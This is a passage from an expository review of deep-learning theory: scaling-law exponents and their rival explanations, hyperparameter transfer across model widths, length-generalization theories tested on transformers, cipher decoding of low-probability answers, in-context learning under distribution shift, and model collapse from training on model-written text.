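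Their fits implied that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) soon corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluding that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. In a test at a budget of 10²¹ operations, the 2.8-billion-parameter model they recommended reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, which was close to the size the earlier fits recommended.

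Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. They compared the fitted exponents with theory. Results for two-layer networks suggested that a should be 1/2, and results on the training algorithm implied that b could be at most 1/2. The fit gave 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b. Neither theoretical result predicted these values. The first was for a much simpler kind of network, and the second, though consistent with the fit, only limits how fast the loss can fall as data grows.

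The classical exponent of 1/2 comes from simple estimation problems, such as estimating a coin's bias from n flips, where the typical error is proportional to n^(−1/2). Several theories of average learning curves also predict an exponent of 1/2 or 1. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For translation, they matched the theory's conditions as closely as they could by fixing the model size, using the same measure of error and taking the median of several runs. The exponents were 0.36 and 0.30 for two model sizes. When they chose the best model size for each amount of data, the exponent was only 0.128.

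The predicted exponent of 1/2 was therefore wrong. Hestness and colleagues could not control the data's distribution or ensure that some network in the class could represent the correct rule, so a violation of either assumption may explain the failure. They also found that better network designs lowered the curve without changing its slope, which suggested that the exponent might come from the data.

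### Which exponent a theory has to match

The measured exponents are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from the colors in a published plot and refitted the formula, which raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

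| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | Whole loss |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | Loss above E |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | Loss above E |

Much of the difference between Kaplan and colleagues' exponents and the others arises because theirs describe the total loss, while the others describe only the part above E. In the corrected fit, E is 1.82 nats. With unlimited parameters, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.88 to 2.28 nats. The part above E falls with an exponent of 0.37, but a straight line through the two total losses on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.10. Between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, the exponent for the total loss is 0.05. A theory that predicts 0.1 and one that predicts 0.37 could therefore both be right about the same curve,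 if the first refers to the total loss and the second to the part above E.

### Rival explanations

One explanation is geometric. Suppose examples are points in a space of d dimensions, and a model's error on a new case is proportional to the distance to the nearest example. Ten times as many examples make the gaps ten times smaller on a line, but only 1.26 times smaller in ten dimensions. The exponent in this simple version is 1/d, and assumptions about smoothness multiply it by a constant. Simon and colleagues credit Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, and Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, with explanations based on the dimension of the data. To test one on text, a researcher must first choose how to represent text as points, and that choice may affect the measured dimension.

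Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate skills, some needed much more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. A model that has learned only the K most common skills makes errors when it needs any other skill, at a rate proportional to K^(−(α−1)). If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, K grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the parameter exponent is α − 1. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, K grows only as D^(1/α), where D is the amount of training data, and the data exponent is (α − 1)/α.

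In the simple skills formula, both exponents depend on α alone, so one can be calculated from the other. A parameter exponent of p implies a data exponent of p/(1 + p). Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to their 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected that fit. Their parameter exponent of 0.35 implies 0.26, but their data exponent is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, so the formula no longer matches well.

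The same data exponent follows from much older laws about words. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from Zipf's law of word frequencies. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, which states that the number of different words in a text grows more slowly than the text. Heaps' law leads in turn to Hilberg's hypothesis, which states that part of the total information in a text of t tokens grows in proportion to t and the rest grows as a smaller power of t.

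Dębowski illustrates the connection with an artificial source of text. Each token consists of a number, drawn with Zipf-like frequencies, and a bit fixed for that number by a coin flip. A learner can't predict the bit when its number first appears, but can afterwards if it remembers the bit. The avoidable loss per token is therefore proportional to the rate at which new numbers appear. If the count of different numbers grows as t^0.8, this rate falls as t^(−0.2), so the data exponent is 0.2. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter had derived the same relation for a learner that memorizes, though he called the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model".

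Dębowski and two colleagues had earlier estimated Hilberg's exponent as 0.8 by compressing large collections of text. That value gives predicted exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters, which Dębowski compares with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 and 0.076. He points out that the estimates come from collections of different sizes, billions of tokens in one case and trillions in the other, although Kaplan and colleagues' largest training set had 23 billion tokens. The mismatch more likely arises because the predictions are for the loss above the unavoidable part, while Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss. The prediction of 0.2 for data is too low compared with the exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 for the loss above E.

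Another problem is that Dębowski's derivation requires a Zipf exponent α above 1. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured 0.935 on one collection of Wikipedia text and 0.944 on OpenWebText. With these values, the formula (α − 1)/α gives a negative scaling exponent, so loss would rise with more data.

Other mechanisms can produce power-law scaling without power laws in the data. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap makes the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so interference falls as a power of the network's width even if all features are equally common. Yizhou Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that superposition can produce power-law scaling in this way.

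These explanations differ on what limits a model, but they all produce power laws, so a straight line on a logarithmic plot isn't evidence for one over another. Enoch and Dohmatob point out that similar curves can come from too little data, too small a model or unfinished training. For example, Hutter's exponent for the amount of data also appears in an analysis of how error falls with the number of training steps. Enoch and Dohmatob's model predicts each word from the one before it and is limited only by the width of its word representations. Its predicted curves closely match measurements on two collections of real text.

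Each explanation can also be adjusted to fit the observed exponent. A data exponent of 0.2 could mean that the data have five dimensions, in the simplest geometric version, or that skill frequencies fall with an exponent of 1.25. Testing either explanation requires measuring the dimension or the frequencies separately and then using that measurement to predict the data exponent.

### Deriving the data exponent from text

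*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tests a theory of how fast loss falls as training data grows. The theory applies when data is the only limit, so that a larger model or longer training would not help. Its main idea is that more training text lets a model use words from further back when predicting the next one.

The derivation uses two measurable properties of text. H_n is the average log loss of an ideal predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. As n grows, H_n falls toward a limit H_∞, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume the difference H_n − H_∞ shrinks as n^(−γ). They also assume the correlation between tokens n positions apart weakens as n^(−β). They measure this correlation by comparing how often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance with how often it would occur by chance.

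A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from random variation in the training text. With P training tokens, this noise is proportional to P^(−1/2). The correlation at distance n exceeds it when n^(−β) is greater than P^(−1/2), up to a constant, so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within that range, its loss is close to the ideal loss for a context of that length. The loss above H_∞ then falls as the usable context raised to the power −γ, which gives

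L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

With γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long, which lowers the avoidable loss by 35%. The data exponent is γ/(2β) = 0.325/1.76, or 0.185.

Those values come from TinyStories, a set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Cagnetta and colleagues also used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on different amounts of each and measured how fast the loss fell.

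| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (ideal loss against context length) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlation against distance) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all training sets in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

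The predictions are close, and the theory correctly predicts a steeper curve for the stories than for the encyclopedia. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger training sets, until its 95% interval no longer contains the predicted 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length, which may explain the decline.

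The measurements also distinguish this theory from one of its rivals. In Dębowski's artificial source, the data exponent is γ rather than γ/(2β). With the measured values of γ, the exponents would be 0.325 and 0.265, roughly twice the slopes that Cagnetta and colleagues found.

For each context length n, one can plot the loss on tokens that have exactly n predecessors against the amount of training data. These curves lie far apart, but the theory also predicts that multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) will move them all onto a single curve. They did line up on both collections, and on TinyStories the match was visibly worse for values of β outside its measured range.

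A LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories was an exception, with curves that lined up best at a β of about 0.65, below the measured 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues say this does not affect their main conclusion, because the slope of the total loss still agreed with 0.185. But a β of 0.65 would predict a slope of 0.25, so the curves and the slope imply different values of β for the same model.

How strongly the agreement supports the theory depends partly on how γ was estimated. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens there are about 550 billion possible three-token contexts, so nobody can estimate H_n for long contexts by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues used the losses of their best-trained models as estimates of the ideal loss. γ describes how one model's loss depends on context length, while the predicted exponent describes how loss changes between models trained on different amounts of data,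 so the method isn't circular. Other kinds of model, including one that is not a transformer, gave compatible values. But a developer would have to train a good model on a large sample of the text before using the formula, so it is less useful for predicting in advance than its lack of adjustable parameters suggests.

The estimates for WikiText are less reliable than those for TinyStories. γ is fitted to only three points, and because the correlations do not follow a single power law, β describes only the first 32 positions. The formula applies to the loss above H_∞, but the fits for γ and the learning curves use the total loss, which assumes H_∞ is zero. Subtracting a positive H_∞ would raise both γ and the measured slope, so the predicted and measured slopes might no longer agree.

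The largest training sets gave a usable context of only a few tens of tokens. If that context starts at 30 tokens and grows according to the TinyStories exponents, 10,000 times as much text would extend it to about 5,600 tokens. The prediction would then depend on correlations between tokens thousands of positions apart, where the measured power laws may not hold. The GPT-2-style models also went through their training text at least eight times, whereas developers often use most pretraining text only once.

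The prediction therefore held under narrower conditions, for small collections of text and models limited by data alone. Because it was quantitative and could easily have failed, it is stronger evidence than a theory that only explains why the curve is a power law. It does not cover the parameter exponent or rule out a different design that learns faster. Convolutional networks can learn faster than transformers on artificial languages with a hierarchical structure.

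### From infinitely wide networks to practical settings

Theory has had more practical success in predicting how to train a large model than in predicting its loss. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's analysis produced a way to scale learning rates, called maximal update parameterization, that lets developers tune a small model and reuse its settings on a wider one.

A learning rate that suits a narrow network may be far too high for a wide one. A neuron in a layer of width m adds up m inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows as √m. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes can add up in proportion to m. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 makes the random sum 10 times as large, but can make the coordinated one 100 times as large.

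Maximal update parameterization writes each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width. Yang and Hu chose the powers so that the network's internal features keep changing by a moderate amount no matter how wide it is. The theory predicts that the best constant will be nearly the same at every width.

An earlier theory of infinitely wide networks left out this change in the features. In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues analyzed networks of width m with the usual 1/√m output scaling. As these networks get wider, each weight moves less during training, but the small movements still add up to a large change in the output. In the infinite-width limit, the features don't change at all, and training becomes equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that theorists can solve exactly. The solution accurately predicts the error of networks in this regime.

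Most networks don't behave as the kernel theory describes, and they often need less data than it predicts because they learn useful features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which the same 200-neuron network either learns features or follows the kernel theory, depending on how its output is scaled. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and turned toward the directions that mattered for the task. When it was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, yet the loss still fell. So the kernel theory failed on ordinary networks because of how it scaled the output, not because it assumed infinite width. The theory may still apply to some post-training, since recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes language models only slightly.

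The successful 2022 test on transformers, in the version Simon and colleagues reproduce, used WikiText-2, which has only about two million tokens. They report that settings also transfer from one model to a production-size one and remain close to the best, as long as both models are wide enough.

The theory describes the limit of infinite width and does not specify how wide is enough. The method is useful only if the best settings stabilize at widths that developers can afford to train. Three later groups found evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. This helps explain why the transfer works, but it is an empirical finding that the original theorem does not imply.

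Transfer across depth requires a separate theory. Theorists can scale each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/depth or 1/√depth, and both choices have a stable limit. Transformers trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit matters more. Another rule adjusts the learning rate for the number of examples per training step. When that number doubles, the learning rate should also double under plain gradient descent, but for the adaptive methods that developers use on language models, theory suggests multiplying it by only √2.

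The prediction about width held, but it only concerns which settings are best, not how low the loss will be with them.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues see such results as the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. Like mechanics in physics, it would predict the average behavior of a large system without following every part. Their evidence includes simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, similarities between networks trained in different ways, and simple measured laws such as the scaling laws. They compare these laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers knew before anyone could derive them.

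Their best example of a measured law with an explanation concerns curvature. If the loss near its minimum is ax²/2, where a is the curvature, and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa. Once a exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in several image networks the largest curvature rose to about 2/η during training and stayed there while the loss kept falling. By the simple formula, training should have diverged. Later analysis showed that the oscillations push the network toward flatter regions. Those experiments used all the training data in every step, which nobody does when training a large language model.

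Simple scaling laws make an underlying theory seem possible. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the gas laws and hoped for a theory that would explain them. Six years later, Simon and colleagues still list predicting the exponents in advance as an open problem and call it a decisive test for any theory of scaling. They describe Cagnetta and colleagues' result as recent progress on this problem. They also concede that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning and that developers found most of their training methods by trial and error.

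Sceptics argue that if a theory existed, decades of work would have found it. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting systems are recent, that experiments are now cheap and quick, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. Another objection is that solvable models are far too simple to explain a large language model. They answer that partial theories can be useful without explaining the whole, and cite the transfer of settings between model sizes. This is their strongest reply because it rests on a method that already works.

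Others object that a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to describe a model's behavior, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, with the study of its internal mechanisms in between. A theory could therefore predict loss well without predicting how a model will respond to a particular prompt. They also agree with those who say the field lacks a theory of data, but answer that it needs both that and learning mechanics. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula supports this answer, since its two exponents come from the text but it works only for networks that learn quickly within the usable context.

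A final objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people working with AI to make the main advances during a transitional period, and add that human oversight of AI will need a theory people can understand. None of their evidence about neural networks bears on their forecast of who will make the advances.

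## Predictions for data unlike the original training data

The bounds and scaling laws so far apply to new text from the same source as the training text. People also use language models on documents longer than those in training and on tasks whose answers almost nobody has written before. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. Standard guarantees don't cover these distribution shifts, because their proofs compare the average loss on a sample with the average loss on its source.

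Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of inputs from the source of its training data, and contracts make up 1% of that source. The model could be wrong about every contract, since those errors would account for only half of the 2%. At a law firm where half the inputs are contracts, its error rate could then be about 50%.

### Bounds with a distance term

The contract example is a covariate shift, which *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) defines as a change in how often inputs occur while the correct answer to each input stays the same. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a well-known bound for models that sort inputs into two groups and then meet inputs from a new source:

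error on the new source ≤ error on the training source + D + λ.

Two models in the class may disagree more often on one source than on the other. D is the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs of models. The term λ is the lowest sum of errors on the two sources that any single model in the class can reach.

To prove the bound, let g be the model that reaches λ. On the new source, the error rate of a model h is at most g's error rate plus the rate at which h and g disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D higher than on the training source, where h and g disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the result.

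For large language models, D is usually too large for the bound to be useful. If every training text is shorter than 1,000 tokens and every new text is longer, a rich class of networks will contain two that agree on all the short texts and disagree on all the long ones, so D is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Calculating λ requires correct answers for the new data, and with those answers researchers could measure the error directly. They can estimate a distance by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, but the classifier would easily separate legal from medical text even if a language model handled both well. The bound therefore can't be tested as stated for these models.

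### Longer inputs

Theorists who study length generalization, the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training, ask which rule a network learns from short inputs and whether that rule also works on long ones, instead of measuring the distance between data sources. As in Reizinger and colleagues' toy language, the training data alone don't determine which rule the network learns, so predicting it requires a measure of the rules' simplicity.

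In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) measure a task's simplicity by the length of the RASP-L program that solves it. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. RASP-L programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They can compare positions in the input or move to the next one, but they cannot do general arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably work on inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

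Copying illustrates what the conjecture predicts. To copy "c a d b", a model can find the token it has just written in the input and write the token that came next. Researchers call the part of a transformer that does this an induction head. The rule works at any length as long as no token repeats. But if the input is "a b a a b" and the model has written "a b a", the rule doesn't determine the next token, because "a" is followed once by "a" and twice by "b" in the input. Matching several tokens at once helps only until a longer passage repeats. A rule that always works must count back by a distance that depends on the length of the input, which RASP-L does not allow.

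Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to copy strings. After training on strings of up to 40 distinct tokens, the models copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings used only two different tokens, the models failed on longer ones. They also failed at parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, and did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training.

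The researchers then used the conjecture to change the results. They had the model write down the running parity as it worked through the string, with labels to mark positions, so that each step needed only a short program. Most models trained on strings longer than about 35 tokens then solved strings of 50. For finding the most common token in a string, the researchers designed written steps that look natural to people but require a longer program, and these steps made performance worse. These predictions were made before the measurements and could have failed, so they support the conjecture better than its match with known results does. The conjecture is still informal, though, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

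### A theorem about eventual success

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced RASP-L with a language defined precisely enough to prove that no program exists for a given task. Their language extends C-RASP, whose main operation counts the earlier positions that meet some condition. Programs can add, subtract and compare these counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the totals. Parity depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, and they proved that no program in their language can compute it for all lengths.

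The theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner receives the correct output for every input up to length n/2. It then picks a transformer that reproduces all those outputs and nearly minimizes a measure of complexity. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some length N₀, any transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length n.

The proof works by elimination. The complexity measure leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input of finite length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain.

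Real training is far from this ideal. There are about 10¹⁵ binary strings of length 50, and a real model sees a tiny sample of them. It learns by gradient descent, which might not find the least complex transformer that fits. The main theorem also doesn't rule out success on tasks with no program. For these tasks, Huang and colleagues argue separately that the idealized transformers can carry only limited information from the first half of an input to the second. Doubling the length of a string doubles the information needed to copy it but adds only a constant amount to what the transformer can carry.

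Researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the models succeeded and failed where the theory predicted. The researchers also used 17 simple formal languages that an earlier group had assembled. They found programs of the kind the theory requires for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The models handled longer inputs for the 13 languages but not the other four, one of which only requires checking that the last symbol other than "e" is a "b". The researchers had searched for training settings that worked up to length 100, so the result shows that a suitable setting existed for each of the 13 languages, not that any reasonable setting would work.

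The theorem doesn't give a value for N₀, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) later proved that no computable bound exists for C-RASP, even for programs with only two layers. A valid threshold must grow faster with program size than any computable function, as *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) explains. A model that fails after training on length 50, or even 50 million, therefore doesn't contradict the theorem's guarantee of eventual success.

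One such failure was already known for parity on strings that contain at most k copies of the symbol "a". A C-RASP program exists for every k, so the theory predicts success, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers fail even at k = 50. The paper attributes this to the amount of data required. It proves that, for a restricted version of C-RASP with computable bounds, a number of examples exponential in the size of the program is enough. The bound is exponential in k for parity with at most k copies, but only polynomial in k for checking that a string has more than k copies, and models extended much better on tasks of the second kind in the paper's experiments. The explanation is plausible, but both bounds are upper limits on the data needed, so they don't prove that parity with at most k copies requires so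 many examples.

### Seven theories on the same tasks

C-RASP is one of several theories about what transformers can do. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) turned seven of these theories into predictions of success or failure on 19 tasks. They trained small transformers on a range of input sizes, then tested whether models trained on sizes up to 32 still worked at 256. They also gave the tasks to five pretrained models, including GPT-5, with reasoning switched off.

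The table gives the number of correct predictions for three of the theories. The star-free theory assumes that each attention head, a part of a transformer that retrieves information from earlier text, retrieves it from exactly one position. The TC⁰ theory predicts success on anything that a certain class of shallow circuits can compute. The bottom row gives the score for predicting failure every time, calculated from the reported outcomes.

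| Theory | Same size as training (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Always predicting failure | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP was the best of the seven in every column. For longer inputs, where its theorem applies most directly, it predicted three more tasks correctly than always predicting failure would have. Pretrained models passed only two of the 17 tasks, so always predicting failure would have been correct for 15, compared with 12 for C-RASP. C-RASP's score is therefore no evidence that it describes pretrained models.

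Some correct predictions of failure may also be right for the wrong reason. The idealized learner in Huang and colleagues' theorem fits its training data perfectly and then fails on longer strings. But on parity with strings of eight bits and 65,536 training examples, the small models got only 50 to 59% of a sample of the training examples right. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle was optimization.

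One of the three wrong predictions about longer inputs is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears. The task was to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it. C-RASP cannot do this for all strings, but 5 of 27 model designs learned it and still worked at size 256. The test strings were random sequences of four symbols in which neighbors always differed, so the most recent occurrence was within ten positions about 97% of the time. A model that looks back only a short way can therefore exceed the 90% threshold for success without learning a fully general rule.

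### Copying and retrieval in pretrained models

Pretraining might give a model abilities that a small transformer would not develop from training on one task. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this with copying and with retrieval, in which the model reports the token just before or just after a given token. Theory predicts that retrieving the token before is as hard as retrieving the token after. It also predicts that when the given token appears several times, a model that learns to use the first occurrence should still succeed on longer inputs, but one that learns to use the last occurrence should not.

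The researchers gave strings of 10 to 50 tokens to four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model was better at retrieving the token to the right than the token to the left, a difference the theory doesn't predict. The models also did poorly on the first-occurrence task, which theory predicts transformers can learn to extend. By contrast, they copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly.

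The models' success on short strings did not extend to longer text. When they copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin, errors almost always began just after a token that was followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph. An induction head would have to choose between several matches at that point, so the theory had correctly identified the weakness, even though tests on short strings didn't reveal it.

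Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using strings of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Accuracy stayed perfect on the six tasks that have a C-RASP program and fell on the four that don't. They reported only training runs whose loss had converged to zero. This fits the theorem's premise of a perfect fit more closely, but it leaves out runs that failed to learn the training strings.

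More recent models have had the same weakness. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models to copy strings made up of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. All of them miscopied a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones. In a separate test of three models on strings of length 1,000, accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. The researchers set Gemini's reasoning to low and turned reasoning off for the Chinese models.

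Wen and colleagues also showed that the weakness depends on how the network represents position. They gave each token a row and a column instead of a single position number and put the input and the copy on separate lines, so each token was in the same column as its copy. One-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 tokens then copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theorem, which covers only networks with ordinary position numbers or none at all and so doesn't show that transformers in general cannot learn to copy long repetitive strings.

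Every theory in Altabaa and colleagues' comparison concerns a single pass through the network, whereas a reasoning model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of their task settings up to the largest size tested, 128. Zhou and colleagues' parity experiment had shown the same effect on a small scale. The prediction about length therefore held more narrowly, for models that were trained or fine-tuned on a single task and answered without intermediate steps.

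### Answers with low probability

An input can also be unusual because its correct answer is text that rarely occurs. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the pretraining objective that models would do worse on such inputs, even in tasks where the answer's probability should not matter.

Decoding a simple cipher is a task of this kind. Suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the evidence so far favors the correct word over another by 10 to 1. If the other word is 100 times as common in that context, a model that combines the two sources of information will favor the wrong word by 10 to 1. If a model can decode the word with certainty, the word's frequency should make no difference. The argument therefore predicts an effect of word frequency only where decoding is unreliable, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that were hard for models.

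When GPT-4 decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% if it was a low-probability one. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examined the same kind of task with GPT-4 writing out its steps. Accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. The number of steps and how common the shift is online also affected accuracy. A shift of 13 is common online because people often use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

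In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models in many cases, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it still did better when the answer was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

The prediction that models would decode common sentences more accurately than rare ones came from an argument about training rather than from a theorem. It gave the direction of the difference but not its size. It held for the models of 2023 and 2024, and it could have failed, since the cipher is no easier to apply to common sentences. It can't be extended to newer models without testing them, because the difference must nearly disappear on any task that a model almost always gets right.

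### New tasks in the prompt

With in-context learning, the examples in the prompt are the training data for a task, so two kinds of shift can occur. The task may be unlike those in pretraining, or the question may be unlike the examples before it.

Researchers often use linear regression to study how models handle unfamiliar tasks, because the best possible answer is known. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new input. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, found that transformers came close to ordinary least squares, the standard method for such problems. Transformers handled mild shifts in the data better than a simpler kind of network did, but their performance worsened under severe ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*,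 models trained on a narrow range of linear rules worked only within that range, while models trained on a wide enough range worked for every linear rule.

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) gives a bound on the error on a new task that includes a term for the distance between the distribution of tasks in pretraining and the distribution in use. The term is zero when the two distributions are the same. Researchers could calculate it in the regression experiments, where they choose both distributions. Nobody can calculate it for a model trained on web text, because nobody can list the tasks in the text or say how often each occurred. Ben-David's bound has the same difficulty.

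Adrian de Wynter ran a much larger test on language models in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), with nine formal tasks and 1.89 million predictions per model. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. With more examples, accuracy improved, and the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered less. But accuracy fell when the questions came from a different distribution than the examples, particularly with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. It also varied widely between formally similar tasks. These results don't contradict PAC guarantees, which require the examples and the test questions to come from the same distribution.

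### Training on text that models wrote

As model-written text spreads online, new models may learn from the output of old ones. Theorists have asked what happens if this repeats over many generations. They can work out the answer by hand for a model as simple as a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

Suppose the real data have variance v. The first model estimates the mean and variance from n real samples, and each later model does the same with n samples from the model before it. The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because the sample mean lies closer to its sample than the true mean does, this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations, the expected variance is

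v(1 − 1/n)^t.

With 100 samples per generation, 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected value of the estimate at v, but a typical chain of models still loses variance at about the same rate. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1, and equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance. The variance of almost every chain therefore shrinks toward zero, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at v.

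When each language model is trained only on text generated by the previous one, rare expressions disappear first. If an expression makes up one in a million entries, a sample of a million entries has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that copies the frequencies in a sample without the expression will never produce it, and neither will any later model.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this effect widely known as "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the previous one. Quality fell over the generations, but only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

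The bell curve also shows why keeping the original data makes such a difference. Suppose the variance v is known and each model estimates only the mean. If each generation uses only the latest n samples, it adds a new random error with variance v/n, so the total variance keeps growing. If each generation pools all the samples so far, the new batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i, so the error it adds is i times smaller and the variance of that error is i² times smaller. The total variance is then v/n times the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

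| Data used in each generation | Expected squared error after 100 generations (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Latest model's samples only, same number each time | 100 |
| Latest model's samples only, number growing with each generation | 5.2 |
| All samples so far, including the real ones | 1.63 |

In the middle row, each generation has as much data as in the bottom row, but none of it is real. The error grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

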